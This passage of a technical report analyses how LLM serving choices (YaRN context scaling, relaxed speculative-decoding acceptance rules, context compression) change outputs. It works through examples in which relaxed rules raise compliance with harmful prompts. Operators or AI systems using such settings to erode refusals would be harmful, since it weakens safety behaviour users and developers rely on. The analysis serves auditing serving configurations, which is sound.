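| 2 | 4.36 | 4.08 | 4.07 |
| 4 | 7.09 | 4.27 | 4.19 |
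| 8 | Over 10 | 4.64 | 4.37 |
| 16 | Over 100 | 5.23 | 4.61 |

These windows fit within the original limit, so the extension brought no benefit, and every method made the model worse. YaRN degraded it the least, but the degradation grew with s, so an operator who sets a large s just in case lowers quality on every request.

More recent papers disagree on how much extending the context window hurts performance on short texts. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) found that YaRN extended its models from 4,000 tokens to 8,000 and 16,000 without a major loss of performance at the original length. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports lower scores on short language-understanding tasks and on RULER at 8,000 tokens for an 8B Llama model and the much smaller SmolLM. Its method, which gives each attention head its own frequencies and scaling, recovers only part of the loss. The papers tested different models and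 tasks, which may explain the disagreement.

### Turning YaRN on

Operators stretch the window because long tasks can exceed a model's default limit. According to *Davinci-Tool* (2026), Alibaba released Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with no RoPE scaling configured and a position limit of 40,960 tokens, though their model cards also list an extended length of 131,072 tokens with YaRN. *Davinci-Tool* tested both models without YaRN. On a benchmark that requires a long series of tool calls, the accumulated text exceeded the limit, and neither model got a valid score.

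The setting has a different form in each engine:

| Engine | How the operator sets the factor |
|---|---|
| vLLM | `--hf-overrides` with a `rope_parameters` entry, plus `--max-model-len` |
| SGLang | `--json-model-override-args`, plus `--context-length` |
| llama.cpp | `--rope-scaling yarn --rope-scale 4 --yarn-orig-ctx 32768` |

vLLM's *Context Extension* notes that the engine no longer supports its older `--rope-scaling` flag, although the command in Qwen's documentation for Qwen3 still uses it.

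The same Qwen documentation warns that vLLM implements static YaRN, which keeps the factor the same whatever the input length, "potentially impacting performance on shorter texts". The other widely used open-source engines also keep the factor fixed. A proposed edit titled *remove part about long context modifications* shows that the model card for QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, had the same warning. In *Clarifications on how to use YaRN*, a Hugging Face discussion of Qwen2.5, someone apparently from the Qwen team writes that they tested a factor of 4, that it reaches 128,000 tokens, and that accuracy at shorter lengths may fall.

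Newer models have longer native context windows but raise the same issue. vLLM's deployment guide *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* lists a native limit of 262,144 tokens, or about 1,010,000 with YaRN, and advises operators to leave static YaRN off unless they serve long prompts. For inputs of about 524,000 tokens, vLLM's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B* recommends halving the YaRN factor to 2.

The warnings don't quantify the loss or list the affected tasks. A user who sends a short question usually can't see whether the server has YaRN on.

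### Dynamic scaling and outdated keys

An engine can avoid the penalty on short texts by adjusting the factor to the current length. Dynamic scaling uses s = max(1, l/L), where l is the current length and L is the training length. As long as the prompt and answer together fit within L, the factor is 1 and the output distribution doesn't change. In Peng and colleagues' test, LLaMA-7B's perplexity at 2,048 tokens stayed at 4.05 with dynamic versions of all the methods. At 32,768 tokens, dynamic YaRN had a perplexity of 3.45, the same as static YaRN with a factor of 16.

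Changing s causes a problem in the KV cache if the engine stores keys after rotating them. Each stored key keeps the rotation that was correct when its token arrived, but the new s requires a different rotation for every earlier token.

Suppose a model with a training length of 4,096 writes a long answer under dynamic position interpolation. At token 4,096, the factor s is 1, and the engine stores the token's key at position 4,096. At token 6,144, s is 1.5, and at token 8,192, s is 2, so the engine stores those keys at 6,144/1.5 and 8,192/2, which are also 4,096. Every key after the first 4,096 gets the same position, so the model cannot tell their order from the rotations. Distances to older text are also wrong. Token 2,048 should appear 3,072 positions before token 8,192, but it appears only 2,048 positions before it.

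Peng and colleagues solve this by caching the keys before rotation and rotating them using the current factor whenever the engine reads them. This adds work to every decoding step, which may be one reason engines tend to use a fixed factor. An operator could instead run two copies of the model, one without scaling for short requests and one with YaRN for long ones. A conversation that outgrew the first copy would need to be prefilled again on the second.

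### Self-Extend and related methods

Some methods need no training and keep nearby distances exact. Self-Extend, from 2024, uses ordinary positions for tokens within a neighbour window and coarser positions for those further back. It divides the distant tokens' positions by a group size and rounds down, so several consecutive tokens share one position, then shifts the results so the two ranges join up.

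With a window of 1,024 tokens and groups of four, a distance d beyond the window becomes roughly d/4 + 768. A token 9,024 positions back is treated as if it were about 3,024 back. A model with a training length of 4,096 can handle distances up to 13,312, because 13,312/4 + 768 = 4,096. The positions still encode roughly where a distant passage is, but not the exact order of the tokens within each group of four. The method is lossless when the prompt and answer together fit inside the window, because their positions don't change.

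ReRoPE is similar but gives every token beyond the window the same distance. Peng and colleagues note that it needs two attention passes and did not work with the FlashAttention version of the time, and they left it out of their comparison. Operators can now run it in vLLM through the UCM add-on. UCM's *Rectified Rotary Position Embeddings* recommends setting the window to the model's training length, as in its example for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which uses a window of 32,768 tokens and a limit of 327,680. With the window set this way, requests within the training length should be unaffected. Unlike StreamingLLM, which accepts endless input by deleting tokens, both methods keep the whole text in the cache.

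LongRoPE protects short texts differently. As *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) describes, it searches for a separate scaling factor for each frequency and can leave the first positions of the text unscaled. It also searches for a second set of factors for short inputs, to restore performance at the original length. An engine that switched between the two sets mid-conversation would have the same problem with outdated keys as it would under dynamic scaling.

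### What a stretched model does with long inputs

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) argues that scaling without further training lets a model accept a longer input but not use all of it. The paper compared YaRN, at up to twice the original length, with cutting the input down to the training length, and concluded that YaRN in effect crops the text from which the model can retrieve facts. The proposed cause is that scaling mainly slows the low frequencies, which attention heads rely on when they match tokens by meaning. The shift in angle also grows with distance, so these heads are most disturbed at the distant tokens that the extension was supposed to make available.

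A more recent test gives a better picture of YaRN. Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui (2026), in *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention*, gave Qwen3.5-4B retrieval tasks of about 524,000 tokens, twice its native limit. The model had to find one item among many similar ones, identified either by a random code or by words. They ran 100 prompts per task, and the table shows the percentages correct with full attention:

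| Setting | Random codes | Words |
|---|---|---|
| No extension | 56 | 91 |
| YaRN, s = 2 | 74 | 95 |
| s = 2 without the score multiplier | 77 | 98 |
| YaRN, s = 4 | 89 | 94 |
| s = 4 without the score multiplier | 96 | 99 |

YaRN clearly helped here, even without further training. The table also suggests that the usual rule for choosing s isn't reliable. A factor of 2 should have been enough for this length, and vLLM's guide recommends it for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, but a factor of 4 scored 15 points higher on the harder task.

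The effect of the score multiplier is harder to explain. In Peng and colleagues' tests at s = 4, adding it to the frequency changes improved LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 4.39 to 4.19 at 2,048 tokens and from 4.11 to 3.65 at 8,192. In Kobayashi and colleagues' tests, it lowered retrieval accuracy by 7 points on random codes and 5 on words. One possible reason is that Qwen3.5-4B rotates only 64 of the 256 entries in each key. The engine applies the multiplier through the rotation, so it strengthens only those entries and changes the balance between the part of the key that encodes position and the part that doesn't. In LLaMA, it sharpens the whole attention score. Qwen3.5-4B also uses full attention in only 8 of its 32 layers, which may make it more tolerant of YaRN than the models in the 2025 paper.

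Performance fell sharply at longer context lengths. With s = 4 and no multiplier, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on random codes dropped from 96% at 524,000 tokens to 40% at about a million. Its average over five long-text tasks fell from 82.8 to 63.2, while the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's average fell from 84.4 to 73.2. A server with an advertised window of a million tokens may therefore be much less reliable near the end of that window than in the middle.

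### Factors chosen in training

So far, the operator has added the factor to finished weights, but developers can also train the model further with the new factor so that the weights adapt to it. Peng and colleagues stretched LLaMA-7B's context window 16-fold and trained the model for 400 steps. YaRN alone had raised its perplexity at 2,048 tokens from 4.05 to 4.61, and training lowered it to 4.19. With position interpolation, training lowered perplexity from over 100 to 5.70. They also extended Llama 2 7B and trained it in the same way. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 43.8 to 42.5 with a factor of 16 and to 41.7 with a factor of 32, so a small loss on short questions remained.

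After further training, a model with a stretched window can even outperform one with the original window. *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking* (2025) trained two versions of LLaMA3-8B on reasoning examples of up to 8,000 tokens, one with its original window and one with its window stretched 16-fold. The stretched version answered 54.4% of the test questions correctly, and the other answered 50.7%.

Extending the context window by training produces new weights, which the developer can evaluate with the scaling factor in place before release. The factor is then part of the reference configuration, like DeepSeek's built-in sparse attention. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) cites Olmo 3 as a model trained with a YaRN factor of 8, while Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 have none built in. The paper also reports that a model trained with one factor sometimes performs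 well when served with a larger one. An operator who serves the model this way is again using a configuration that differs from the one in training.

The reference configuration can also be unclear when a developer serves its own model. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-Plus as the hosted version of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with a default window of one million tokens, while the downloadable model's native limit is 262,144. The two versions could use different position settings even on short prompts, so test results for one may not apply to the other.

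### Refusals

No published study appears to have tested a model on the same harmful prompts with the scaling factor on and off. Several studies show that refusals change as prompts get longer, but they didn't alter the position encoding, so they don't measure the factor's effect.

*LongSafety* (2025) took 200 test cases with contexts of over 8,000 words, split the contexts into 100-word paragraphs and rebuilt them at different lengths. The share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 models fell steadily as the context grew. For some other models, the context's relevance to the harmful topic seemed to matter more than its length. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably with the length, type and position of the added text. Some agents refused only after they had started the task, and might already have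 gathered information for it by then.

Length itself may be only a small part of the cause. *LongGuard* (2026) examined guard models, which are classifiers that check text for harmful content. As inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe content they caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average. To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, the paper compared inputs padded with harmless text with inputs that repeated the unsafe text. Detection fell from 76% to 25% with harmless padding, but only from about 85% to 68% with repetition, so most of the loss came from the shrinking share of harmful text. Guard models don't write refusals, but added text could also confound a test of context extension. If an operator compared short prompts without YaRN with long prompts under YaRN, the added text could account for the whole difference.

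Compressing the input instead of stretching the window can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested systems in which a separate encoder condenses the context into a smaller set of vectors. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 99% to 77%. This method changes the model's input rather than its position encoding, so the result doesn't apply to YaRN.

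The small rise in perplexity under YaRN doesn't rule out a large change in refusals. At s = 4, LLaMA-7B's perplexity on texts within its original limit rose by 3.5%. Xu and colleagues' coarse cache raised perplexity by about as much, and it also turned many refusals into answers. YaRN may well affect refusals much less than the cache did, or make some models refuse more often. An easy first test would be to run short harmful prompts at factors of 1 and 4 with everything else held fixed, so that neither prompt length nor dilution could explain a difference.

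## Speculative decoding: exact and relaxed acceptance rules

Unlike the optimizations described so far, speculative decoding does not change the probabilities that the target model computes. Any change in the output therefore comes from the rule the engine uses to accept or reject the draft model's tokens.

The draft model is often a separate small model, but it can also be an extra part of the target. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each include one multi-token prediction (MTP) module, which DeepSeek added to help with training. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek R1 MTP Implementation and Optimization* describes how TensorRT-LLM reuses that module to draft tokens. The engine can also draft without a model. NVIDIA's *Speculative Decoding* describes a method that finds an earlier occurrence of the latest few tokens in the text and proposes the tokens that followed it.

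### One round

Let p(x) be the probability that the target model gives to token x after the text so far, and q(x) the probability that the draft model gives to it. Both already include the effect of temperature and other sampling settings. Wang, Kasa and colleagues (2026), in *DIVERSED*, and Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, describe the standard round:

1. The draft model generates N tokens one at a time, sampling each from q.
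2. The target model reads all N tokens in a single pass and computes p at every position.
3. From left to right, the engine accepts each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, the engine discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the residual distribution, which is proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).
5. If the engine accepts all N tokens, it draws one more from p, which the same pass has already computed.

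The second step is fast because the engine reads the weights once for all N positions. The engine discards the tokens after a rejection because they were generated as a continuation of the rejected token, and it frees their entries in the KV cache.

Suppose a user sends a harmful prompt, and the response can begin with only two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer. The target model assigns the refusing token a probability of 0.7 and the complying token 0.3. The draft model is less likely to refuse, and assigns them 0.4 and 0.6.

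- In 40% of rounds the draft model proposes the refusing token. The ratio p/q is 1.75, so the engine always accepts it.
- In 60% of rounds it proposes the complying token. The ratio is 0.5, so the engine accepts half of these proposals, or 30% of all rounds.
- In the remaining 30% the engine rejects the complying token. The residual is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 for the refusing token and zero for the complying one, so the replacement is always the refusing token.

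The answer therefore begins with a refusal in 40% + 30% = 70% of rounds and with compliance in 30%, the same rates as when the target model generates text without a draft model.

### Why the output follows the target model

The same result holds for any p and q. A token x can enter the answer in two ways. In the first, the draft model proposes it and the engine accepts it, which happens with probability

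q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

Adding this up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate. Since min(p, q) equals p − max(0, p − q), the sum is 1 − Σ max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Both distributions add up to one, so the total by which p exceeds q equals the total by which q exceeds p. Each total is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the total variation distance. So:

acceptance rate = 1 − TV(p, q)

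In the second way, the engine rejects the proposal and draws x as the replacement. The rejection has probability TV(p, q), and the residual distribution gives x the probability max(0, p(x) − q(x))/TV(p, q). The product is max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the two ways together:

min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

This holds for any preceding text, so each token in the answer has the same probability, given the earlier tokens, as it would under the target model. The whole answer therefore also has the same probability as under the target model. In the example, the distance is 0.3 and the acceptance rate is 0.7.

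The proof depends on the residual because, as Wang and colleagues point out, accepted tokens alone do not follow p. In the example, only four in seven accepted tokens begin a refusal, and the replacements raise the overall share to 70%. If a programmer mistakenly drew the replacements from p, the share would be 61%, and nothing in the text would look wrong.

*A Practical Investigation of Training-free Relaxed Speculative Decoding* (Xia, Ribar and Balanca, 2026) calls standard speculative decoding lossless, but it is lossless only relative to the target model as the operator serves it. If that model runs with a 4-bit KV cache, the output follows the model with that cache, not the reference configuration. Small rounding differences are also possible. According to NVIDIA's documentation, TensorRT-LLM usually processes requests with draft tokens using the attention routines meant for prefill,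 which may add numbers in a different order from the single-token routines.

The rule is simpler under greedy decoding. The engine accepts a proposed token only if it is the target model's most likely token, and otherwise replaces it with that token. In the example, a greedy draft model always proposes the complying token, and the engine always replaces it with the refusing token.

### The price of a higher acceptance rate

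Each accepted draft token saves a pass through the target model. If every draft token were accepted independently with the same probability A, a round with N draft tokens would yield (1 − Aᴺ⁺¹)/(1 − A) tokens on average. With four draft tokens, the average is 2.8 at A = 0.7, 3.7 at A = 0.85, and 5 if the engine accepts everything. In practice the acceptance rate depends on the position in the draft, so Wang and colleagues derive a more exact formula.

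An operator can raise the rate without changing the output by finding a draft model closer to the target. The alternative is relaxed acceptance, which admits more tokens from the same draft model. A theorem by Yin and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, sets the terms of this trade. For the rules that waste nothing, at a single token:

rejection rate + TV(output, p) = TV(q, p)

The rejection rate and the output's distance from the target model must add up to at least the distance between the draft and target models, which is fixed once the operator has chosen them. Every percentage point that a relaxed rule takes off the exact rule's rejection rate therefore adds at least one percentage point to the output's distance from the target. If the two models are 0.3 apart, exact acceptance rejects 30% of proposals without changing the output. Accepting every proposal produces the draft model's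 output, which is 0.3 away from the target.

Many relaxed rules have appeared since 2023. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the distribution that each of the main ones produces and sorts them into two families. In the first, interpolation, lenience and learned judges produce blends of the draft and target models' distributions. In the second, speculative cascades and Medusa's typical acceptance produce the draft model's distribution with some tokens removed.

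### Interpolation, lenience and judges

Like exact acceptance, the blending rules always accept a token when q(x) ≤ p(x), meaning the draft model gives it no more probability than the target model does. When q(x) > p(x), they differ from exact acceptance and from each other in how often they accept the token. After a rejection, they all draw from the same residual distribution as exact acceptance.

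Let Δ be the relaxed rule's rejection rate divided by the exact rule's. For a token with q(x) ≤ p(x), proposals contribute q(x) to its output probability and replacements contribute Δ(p(x) − q(x)), for a total of Δp(x) + (1 − Δ)q(x). The output distribution's distance from the target is therefore (1 − Δ) · TV(p, q), so all three rules meet Yin and colleagues' condition. At a given acceptance rate, their outputs are equally far from the target, but the rules raise the probabilities of different tokens.

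Interpolation checks proposals against a weighted average of the two models instead of the target alone. With a weight λ between 0 and 1:

- Rule: accept x with probability min(1, (λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x))/q(x))
- Output: λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x) for every token

With λ = 0.5, the example gives a probability of 0.55 for refusing and 0.45 for complying. The engine rejects 15% of proposals instead of 30%, and the distance from the target distribution is 0.15.

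Several methods share this form and differ mainly in how they set λ. In the simplest, the operator chooses a fixed value. Fuzzy speculative decoding bases acceptance on how much the two models' distributions differ. DIVERSED, Wang and colleagues' method, trains a small network that uses both models' internal states to choose λ for each token. The training rewards correct final answers and high acceptance rates.

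They vary λ because some disagreements between the draft and target models matter much more than others. In an arithmetic problem about birds eating beetles, the engine could accept the draft model's "So" where the target model would have continued differently, and the answer was still correct. In another problem, about a shopping budget, an accepted mismatch led to the wrong price for a pair of shoes.

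A related method, collaborative decoding via speculation (CoS), can use the same kind of average. It can also check proposals against a contrastive distribution, proportional to p(x)/q(x)^λ, which moves the output away from the draft model. With λ = 0.5, the probability of refusing in the example is about 0.74. Relaxed acceptance usually moves answers toward the draft model, but a method that replaces the target distribution can move them toward or away from it.

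Lenience inflates the target model's probability by dividing it by a factor ℓ between 0 and 1:

- Rule: accept x with probability min(1, p(x)/(ℓq(x)))
- Output where q(x) ≤ p(x): Δp(x) + (1 − Δ)q(x)
- Output where q(x) is between p(x) and p(x)/ℓ: q(x)
- Output where q(x) is above p(x)/ℓ: p(x)/ℓ

With ℓ = 0.5, the inflated probability of the complying token is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, the same as the draft model's. The engine therefore accepts every proposal, and the output matches the draft model's distribution of 0.4 for refusing and 0.6 for complying. Compliance on this prompt rises from 30% to 60%. With ℓ = 0.8, the engine accepts 62.5% of the complying proposals, and the output probabilities are 0.625 for refusing and 0.375 for complying.

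The last line of the lenience rule caps a token's output probability at 1/ℓ times its target probability, however high its draft probability is. With ℓ = 0.5, the target probability can at most double. In the 2026 analysis's tests, this ceiling protected answers more than any blending did. A later method, DistillSpec, also tried other ways to inflate p, which loosen the ceiling. For a token with a target probability of 1% and ℓ = 0.5, the ceiling is 2% under the original rule, 4% if the engine divides p by ℓ² and 10% if it raises p to the power ℓ.

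Judge Decoding and AutoJudge use a trained classifier, the judge, to decide whether a mismatch matters:

- Rule: accept x if q(x) ≤ p(x) or the judge approves it; otherwise accept it with probability p(x)/q(x)
- Output where q(x) ≤ p(x): Δp(x) + (1 − Δ)q(x)
- Output where q(x) > p(x) and the judge approves: q(x)
- Output where q(x) > p(x) and the judge does not: p(x)

In the example, if the judge approves the complying token, that token's output probability is 0.6 and the other token's is 0.4. Otherwise, the output keeps the target model's probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The rule doesn't limit how far approval can raise a token's probability above the target model's, so an approved token gets the draft model's full probability even if its probability under the target model is near zero.

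Which mismatches the judge accepts depends on its training, and the two methods train it differently. For its own tests of AutoJudge, *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* followed the official release and trained the judge on mismatches from 7,473 school mathematics problems and 880 programming problems. This training teaches the judge which mismatches spoil a calculation or a program, but it is unlikely to teach it that replacing "I" with "Sure" can turn a refusal into an answer.

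### Typical acceptance and speculative cascades

The second family borrows from truncation sampling, in which an engine removes unlikely tokens before it samples. A rule based only on the target's probabilities defines a set of allowed tokens. The engine accepts any proposal in the set and rejects any outside it. The output is then

q(x) / (the draft model's total probability for the allowed tokens)

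for an allowed token, and zero for the rest. The formula assumes that replacements also follow the draft model within the allowed set. The target model decides which tokens may appear, but among those the draft model decides how often each one does.

Medusa, a method that adds drafting heads to the target model, uses typical acceptance. It allows a token if

p(x) ≥ min(ε, δ · e^(−H))

where H is the entropy of the target's distribution, a measure of how uncertain the target is, and ε and δ are constants. The more uncertain the target, the lower the threshold. Speculative cascades, on the 2026 analysis, use the test from min-p sampling. They allow a token if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

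In the example, H is about 0.61, so the threshold is about 0.05 with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.09, the values Sharma uses for Medusa. Both tokens pass, and their output probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. A speculative cascade with a fraction of 0.1 has a threshold of 0.07 and gives the same result. With a fraction of 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, which excludes the complying token, so the answer always begins with a refusal.

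That last setting shows that these rules can fail to meet Yin and colleagues' condition. The engine rejects 60% of proposals, twice as many as under exact acceptance, and the output distribution is still 0.3 away from the target. An operator might want truncation anyway, because it removes unlikely and possibly incoherent words, but the result should then be compared with sampling from the target model under the same truncation. With the fraction at 0.1, truncating the target directly removes neither token and leaves their probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3, so the acceptance rule causes the entire shift to 0.4 and 0.6. According to the 2026 analysis, earlier papers credited their acceptance rules with gains that came from truncation.

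### CACTUS

*CACTUS* (Hao and Mou, 2026) treats relaxed acceptance as a constrained optimization problem. For each proposed token, the engine finds a modified target distribution h that maximizes the chance of acceptance while keeping the KL divergence of h from the target model's distribution p at or below a chosen limit δ. The solution raises the probability of the proposed token and scales all the others down by a common factor.

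The exact solution has no closed formula, so the engine uses an approximation:

1. Read the target's probability p(x) for the proposed token x.
2. Add a bonus: h(x) = p(x) + √(2δ · p(x)(1 − p(x))), up to a maximum of 1.
3. Accept x with probability min(1, h(x)/q(x)).
4. After a rejection, draw a replacement from the part of h that exceeds q.

The bonus is largest when p(x) is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p(x) approaches 0 or 1. With δ = 0.01, the complying token in the example gets a bonus of 0.065. The engine accepts 61% of complying proposals, and the output probabilities are about 0.365 for the complying token and 0.635 for the other.

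The guarantee is weaker than "divergence at most δ" suggests. Because h depends on which token the draft model proposed, the output is a mixture of many modified distributions. Hao and Mou prove that its divergence from the target is at most the smaller of the draft model's own divergence from the target and a function of δ that starts at zero and never decreases. They have no formula for this function. An operator can therefore make the change as small as desired by lowering δ, but can't calculate the size of the change from δ.

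They also prove that the approximate bonus stays within the limit on h when the exact solution would raise the token's probability to at most 0.5. Above 0.5, the approximation can exceed the limit. For example, with a limit of δ = 0.05, a token with a target probability of 0.9 rises to 0.995, a divergence of about 0.08. This is probably the less worrying case, because the target model already gave the token a high probability.

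Hao and Mou ran their main tests with δ at 0.75 and 1.0. In the example, any δ above about 0.21 makes the engine accept every proposal, so the output probabilities are again the draft model's 0.4 and 0.6. At the tested settings, the bound therefore gives no protection in this example beyond the fact that the output is no further from the target than the draft model is.

Hao and Mou also describe typical acceptance in these terms. For each allowed proposal, it amounts to choosing an h that puts all its probability on the proposed token. This agrees with the 2026 analysis, because an engine that does this for every allowed proposal ends up with the draft model's distribution over the allowed tokens.

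### When the target model is surer of its refusal

At the settings above, several rules turn probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 into the same 0.4 and 0.6. Their results differ when the target model is more confident. The table holds the draft model's probability for the complying token at 60% and shows how often the answer would begin with that token as the target model's probability for it falls.

| Rule and setting | Target gives 30% | Target gives 8% | Target gives 1% |
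|---|---|---|---|
| Exact acceptance | 30% | 8% | 1% |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | 45% | 34% | 30.5% |
| Lenience, ℓ = 0.5 | 60% | 16% | 2% |
| Judge that approves the token | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Typical acceptance, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.09 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Speculative cascade, fraction 0.1 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| CACTUS, δ = 0.75 | 60% | 41% | 13% |

Interpolation does relatively more damage as the target becomes more certain, because half of the draft model's 60% chance of complying gets through even when the target is certain to refuse. Lenience stays close to the target when the target is confident. The two truncation rules change behavior abruptly at a threshold. Under typical acceptance, a prompt that the target refuses 92% of the time gets a complying start 60% of the time, while one that it refuses 99% of the time never does. Two prompts that look almost equally safe under the reference configuration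 can therefore get complying starts at very different rates.

These calculations cover one token, with a draft model whose probabilities differ sharply from the target's. On a harmful prompt, a good draft model will often give refusal a high probability, as the target does, and then none of the rules changes the output much. Relaxed rules also have little room to change the output at most steps. Sharma recorded the target distributions of two small Qwen3 models as they answered 500 chat prompts, and the top token's median probability was 0.97 in one model and 0.99 in the other. At the least certain 5% of steps, it was below 0.34 in the first and 0.39 in the second. Relaxed rules have most of their effect at uncertain steps like these.

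Under the relaxed rules, the probabilities in the table also depend on the draft model. If the operator switches to a draft model that gives the complying token 95%, exact acceptance still yields 30% in the first column, and the operator only loses speed. Lenience stays at its ceiling of 60%, but interpolation rises to 62.5% and typical acceptance to 95%. The choice of draft model is therefore part of the serving configuration under a relaxed rule, and a draft model fine-tuned for speed without safety training can change what the target model's users read.

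### TensorRT-LLM's rule for the thinking phase

DeepSeek-R1 writes a long stretch of reasoning before its answer. NVIDIA's blog post argues that the quality of this thinking text may have limited effect on the final answer, so TensorRT-LLM can check it less strictly. The operator turns this on with the setting `use_relaxed_acceptance_for_thinking`. The rule then works as follows:

1. Take the N tokens that the target model considers most likely.
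2. Remove those that fall too far below the top one, by a margin called delta.
3. Accept the draft token if it is among the rest.

Once the thinking ends, the engine returns to strict acceptance, in which the draft token must match the target model's choice. At the time of the post, the relaxed rule worked only with DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA's example uses the top 10 tokens and a delta of 0.6, and the post reports only a slight loss of accuracy.

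NVIDIA's blog post and its later documentation define delta differently. In the blog post, the engine removes a token if its probability is more than delta below the top token's. In the later documentation, delta is a difference in log probability, and the engine removes token t if log P(top) − log P(t) is greater than delta.

Suppose the example's two tokens come up during the thinking, one leading towards refusing and the other towards helping, and the draft model's top choice is the complying token. Under the blog's definition, the engine would accept that token every time, because the two probabilities differ by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is within 0.6. Under the documentation's definition, it would replace the token every time, because the natural logarithms of the probabilities differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Two operators could therefore use identical settings and get opposite reasoning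 on this prompt. Strict acceptance in the answer would not remove the difference, because the answer continues from the conclusion reached in the thinking.

The gap is wide at other probabilities too:

| Top token's probability | Other tokens need, by the blog's definition | By the documentation's definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | At least 0.3, which is impossible | At least 0.49, which is impossible |
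| 0.7 | At least 0.1 | At least 0.38, which is impossible |
| 0.5 | Nothing beyond a place in the top 10 | At least 0.27 |
| 0.3 | Nothing beyond a place in the top 10 | At least 0.16 |

By the blog's definition, a delta of 0.6 removes none of the top 10 tokens when the top token's probability is 0.6 or lower. In Sharma's two Qwen3 models, this happened at somewhere between 5% and 25% of steps. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger and may give its top token a higher probability. The engine can also accept only tokens that the draft module proposes, so it will seldom accept very unlikely ones.

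Sharma calls the first kind of test additive and the second multiplicative, because limiting the log difference is the same as requiring P(t) to be at least a fixed fraction of P(top). For a delta of 0.6, the fraction is e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. He proves that with an additive margin of 0.6, a draft model's top choice always passes if the model's KL divergence from the target, KL(p‖q), is below about 0.19, however uncertain the target is. The draft model in the example has a divergence of 0.18, so it just qualifies. With the multiplicative test, the guarantee also depends on the top token's probability, and when that is 0.7, it covers divergences only up to about 0.05.

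He also states that TensorRT-LLM uses the multiplicative form, which matches the documentation, but his source is NVIDIA's own material, so this isn't independent confirmation. The code of the installed release shows which definition applies. It is the blog's if the routine subtracts delta from the softmax probabilities, and the documentation's if it subtracts delta from their logarithms. An operator who can't inspect the code can choose a smaller delta. At 0.3, the complying token in the example fails both tests.

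### Other engines

Modular's MAX engine also supports thinking-phase relaxation, as NVIDIA does. Its documentation describes relaxed acceptance for DeepSeek-V3 models with MTP. The relaxed rule uses a flag that marks which requests in a batch are currently inside a thinking block.

According to Sharma, SGLang offers a multiplicative relaxed rule for sampled text. That would make it closer to lenience than to TensorRT-LLM's fixed test, and it would not be limited to reasoning.

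vLLM's *Multi Token Prediction (MTP)*, which covers the version of vLLM for Huawei's Ascend chips, describes two tests, and both are exact. Under greedy decoding, the draft token must match the target's choice. Under sampling, the engine draws a random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with p(x)/q(x), which is the standard rule. An operator who uses these tests can change the draft model without changing the output distribution, while one who turns on relaxed acceptance in another engine has to evaluate the target and draft models together.

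## Measured effects of relaxed acceptance on answers and refusals

A relaxed rule's effect on one token can be calculated from the two models' probabilities, but its effect on whole answers has to be measured. In the broadest set of experiments so far, *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests five relaxed rules on twelve pairs of target and draft models and six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics (GSM8K and AIME24), programming (HumanEval and LiveCodeBench), chat (MT-Bench) and questions about long documents (LongBench-v2). Each of the 360 combinations, or cells, is compared with a run under exact acceptance on the same prompts. The four target models have between 8 and 20 billion parameters.

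### Longer answers

At each rule's most relaxed setting, the engine accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per round on average, but the answers were 1.54 times as long. A round is one pass through the target model, and rounds take up most of the response time. For example, if exact acceptance yields three tokens per round, a 1,000-token answer takes about 333 rounds. A relaxed rule that yields four tokens per round would cut this to 250, but if the answer also grew to 1,500 tokens, it would take 375 rounds and the user would wait longer than under exact acceptance.

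The usual speedup estimate leaves this out. Xia and colleagues correct it by adding a factor for length:

speedup ≈ (L / L′) × T / (1 + Nc)

Here L is the average answer length without relaxation and L′ the length with it. T is the average number of tokens per round, N is the number of draft tokens per round, and c is the time to draft one token relative to one pass through the target model. Relaxation saves time only if it raises T by a larger factor than it raises answer length. With six draft tokens, a round yields at most seven tokens. One pair in the study averaged 3.28 under exact acceptance, so no relaxed rule could save time for that pair if it made answers more than 2.13 times as long.

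Wang, Xu and colleagues found large differences between the rules. The table compares each rule with exact acceptance, averaged over its cells:

| Rule | Tokens per round | Answer length | Rounds | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentored decoding | × 1.21 | × 1.21 | × 0.98 | 3 points |
| CACTUS | × 1.74 | × 2.51 | × 1.31 | 19 points |
| Fuzzy speculative decoding | × 1.22 | × 1.46 | × 1.31 | 21 points |
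| Speculative cascade, optimal rule | × 1.41 | × 1.55 | × 1.01 | 14 points |
| Speculative cascade, token rule | × 1.11 | × 0.96 | × 0.86 | 0.5 points |

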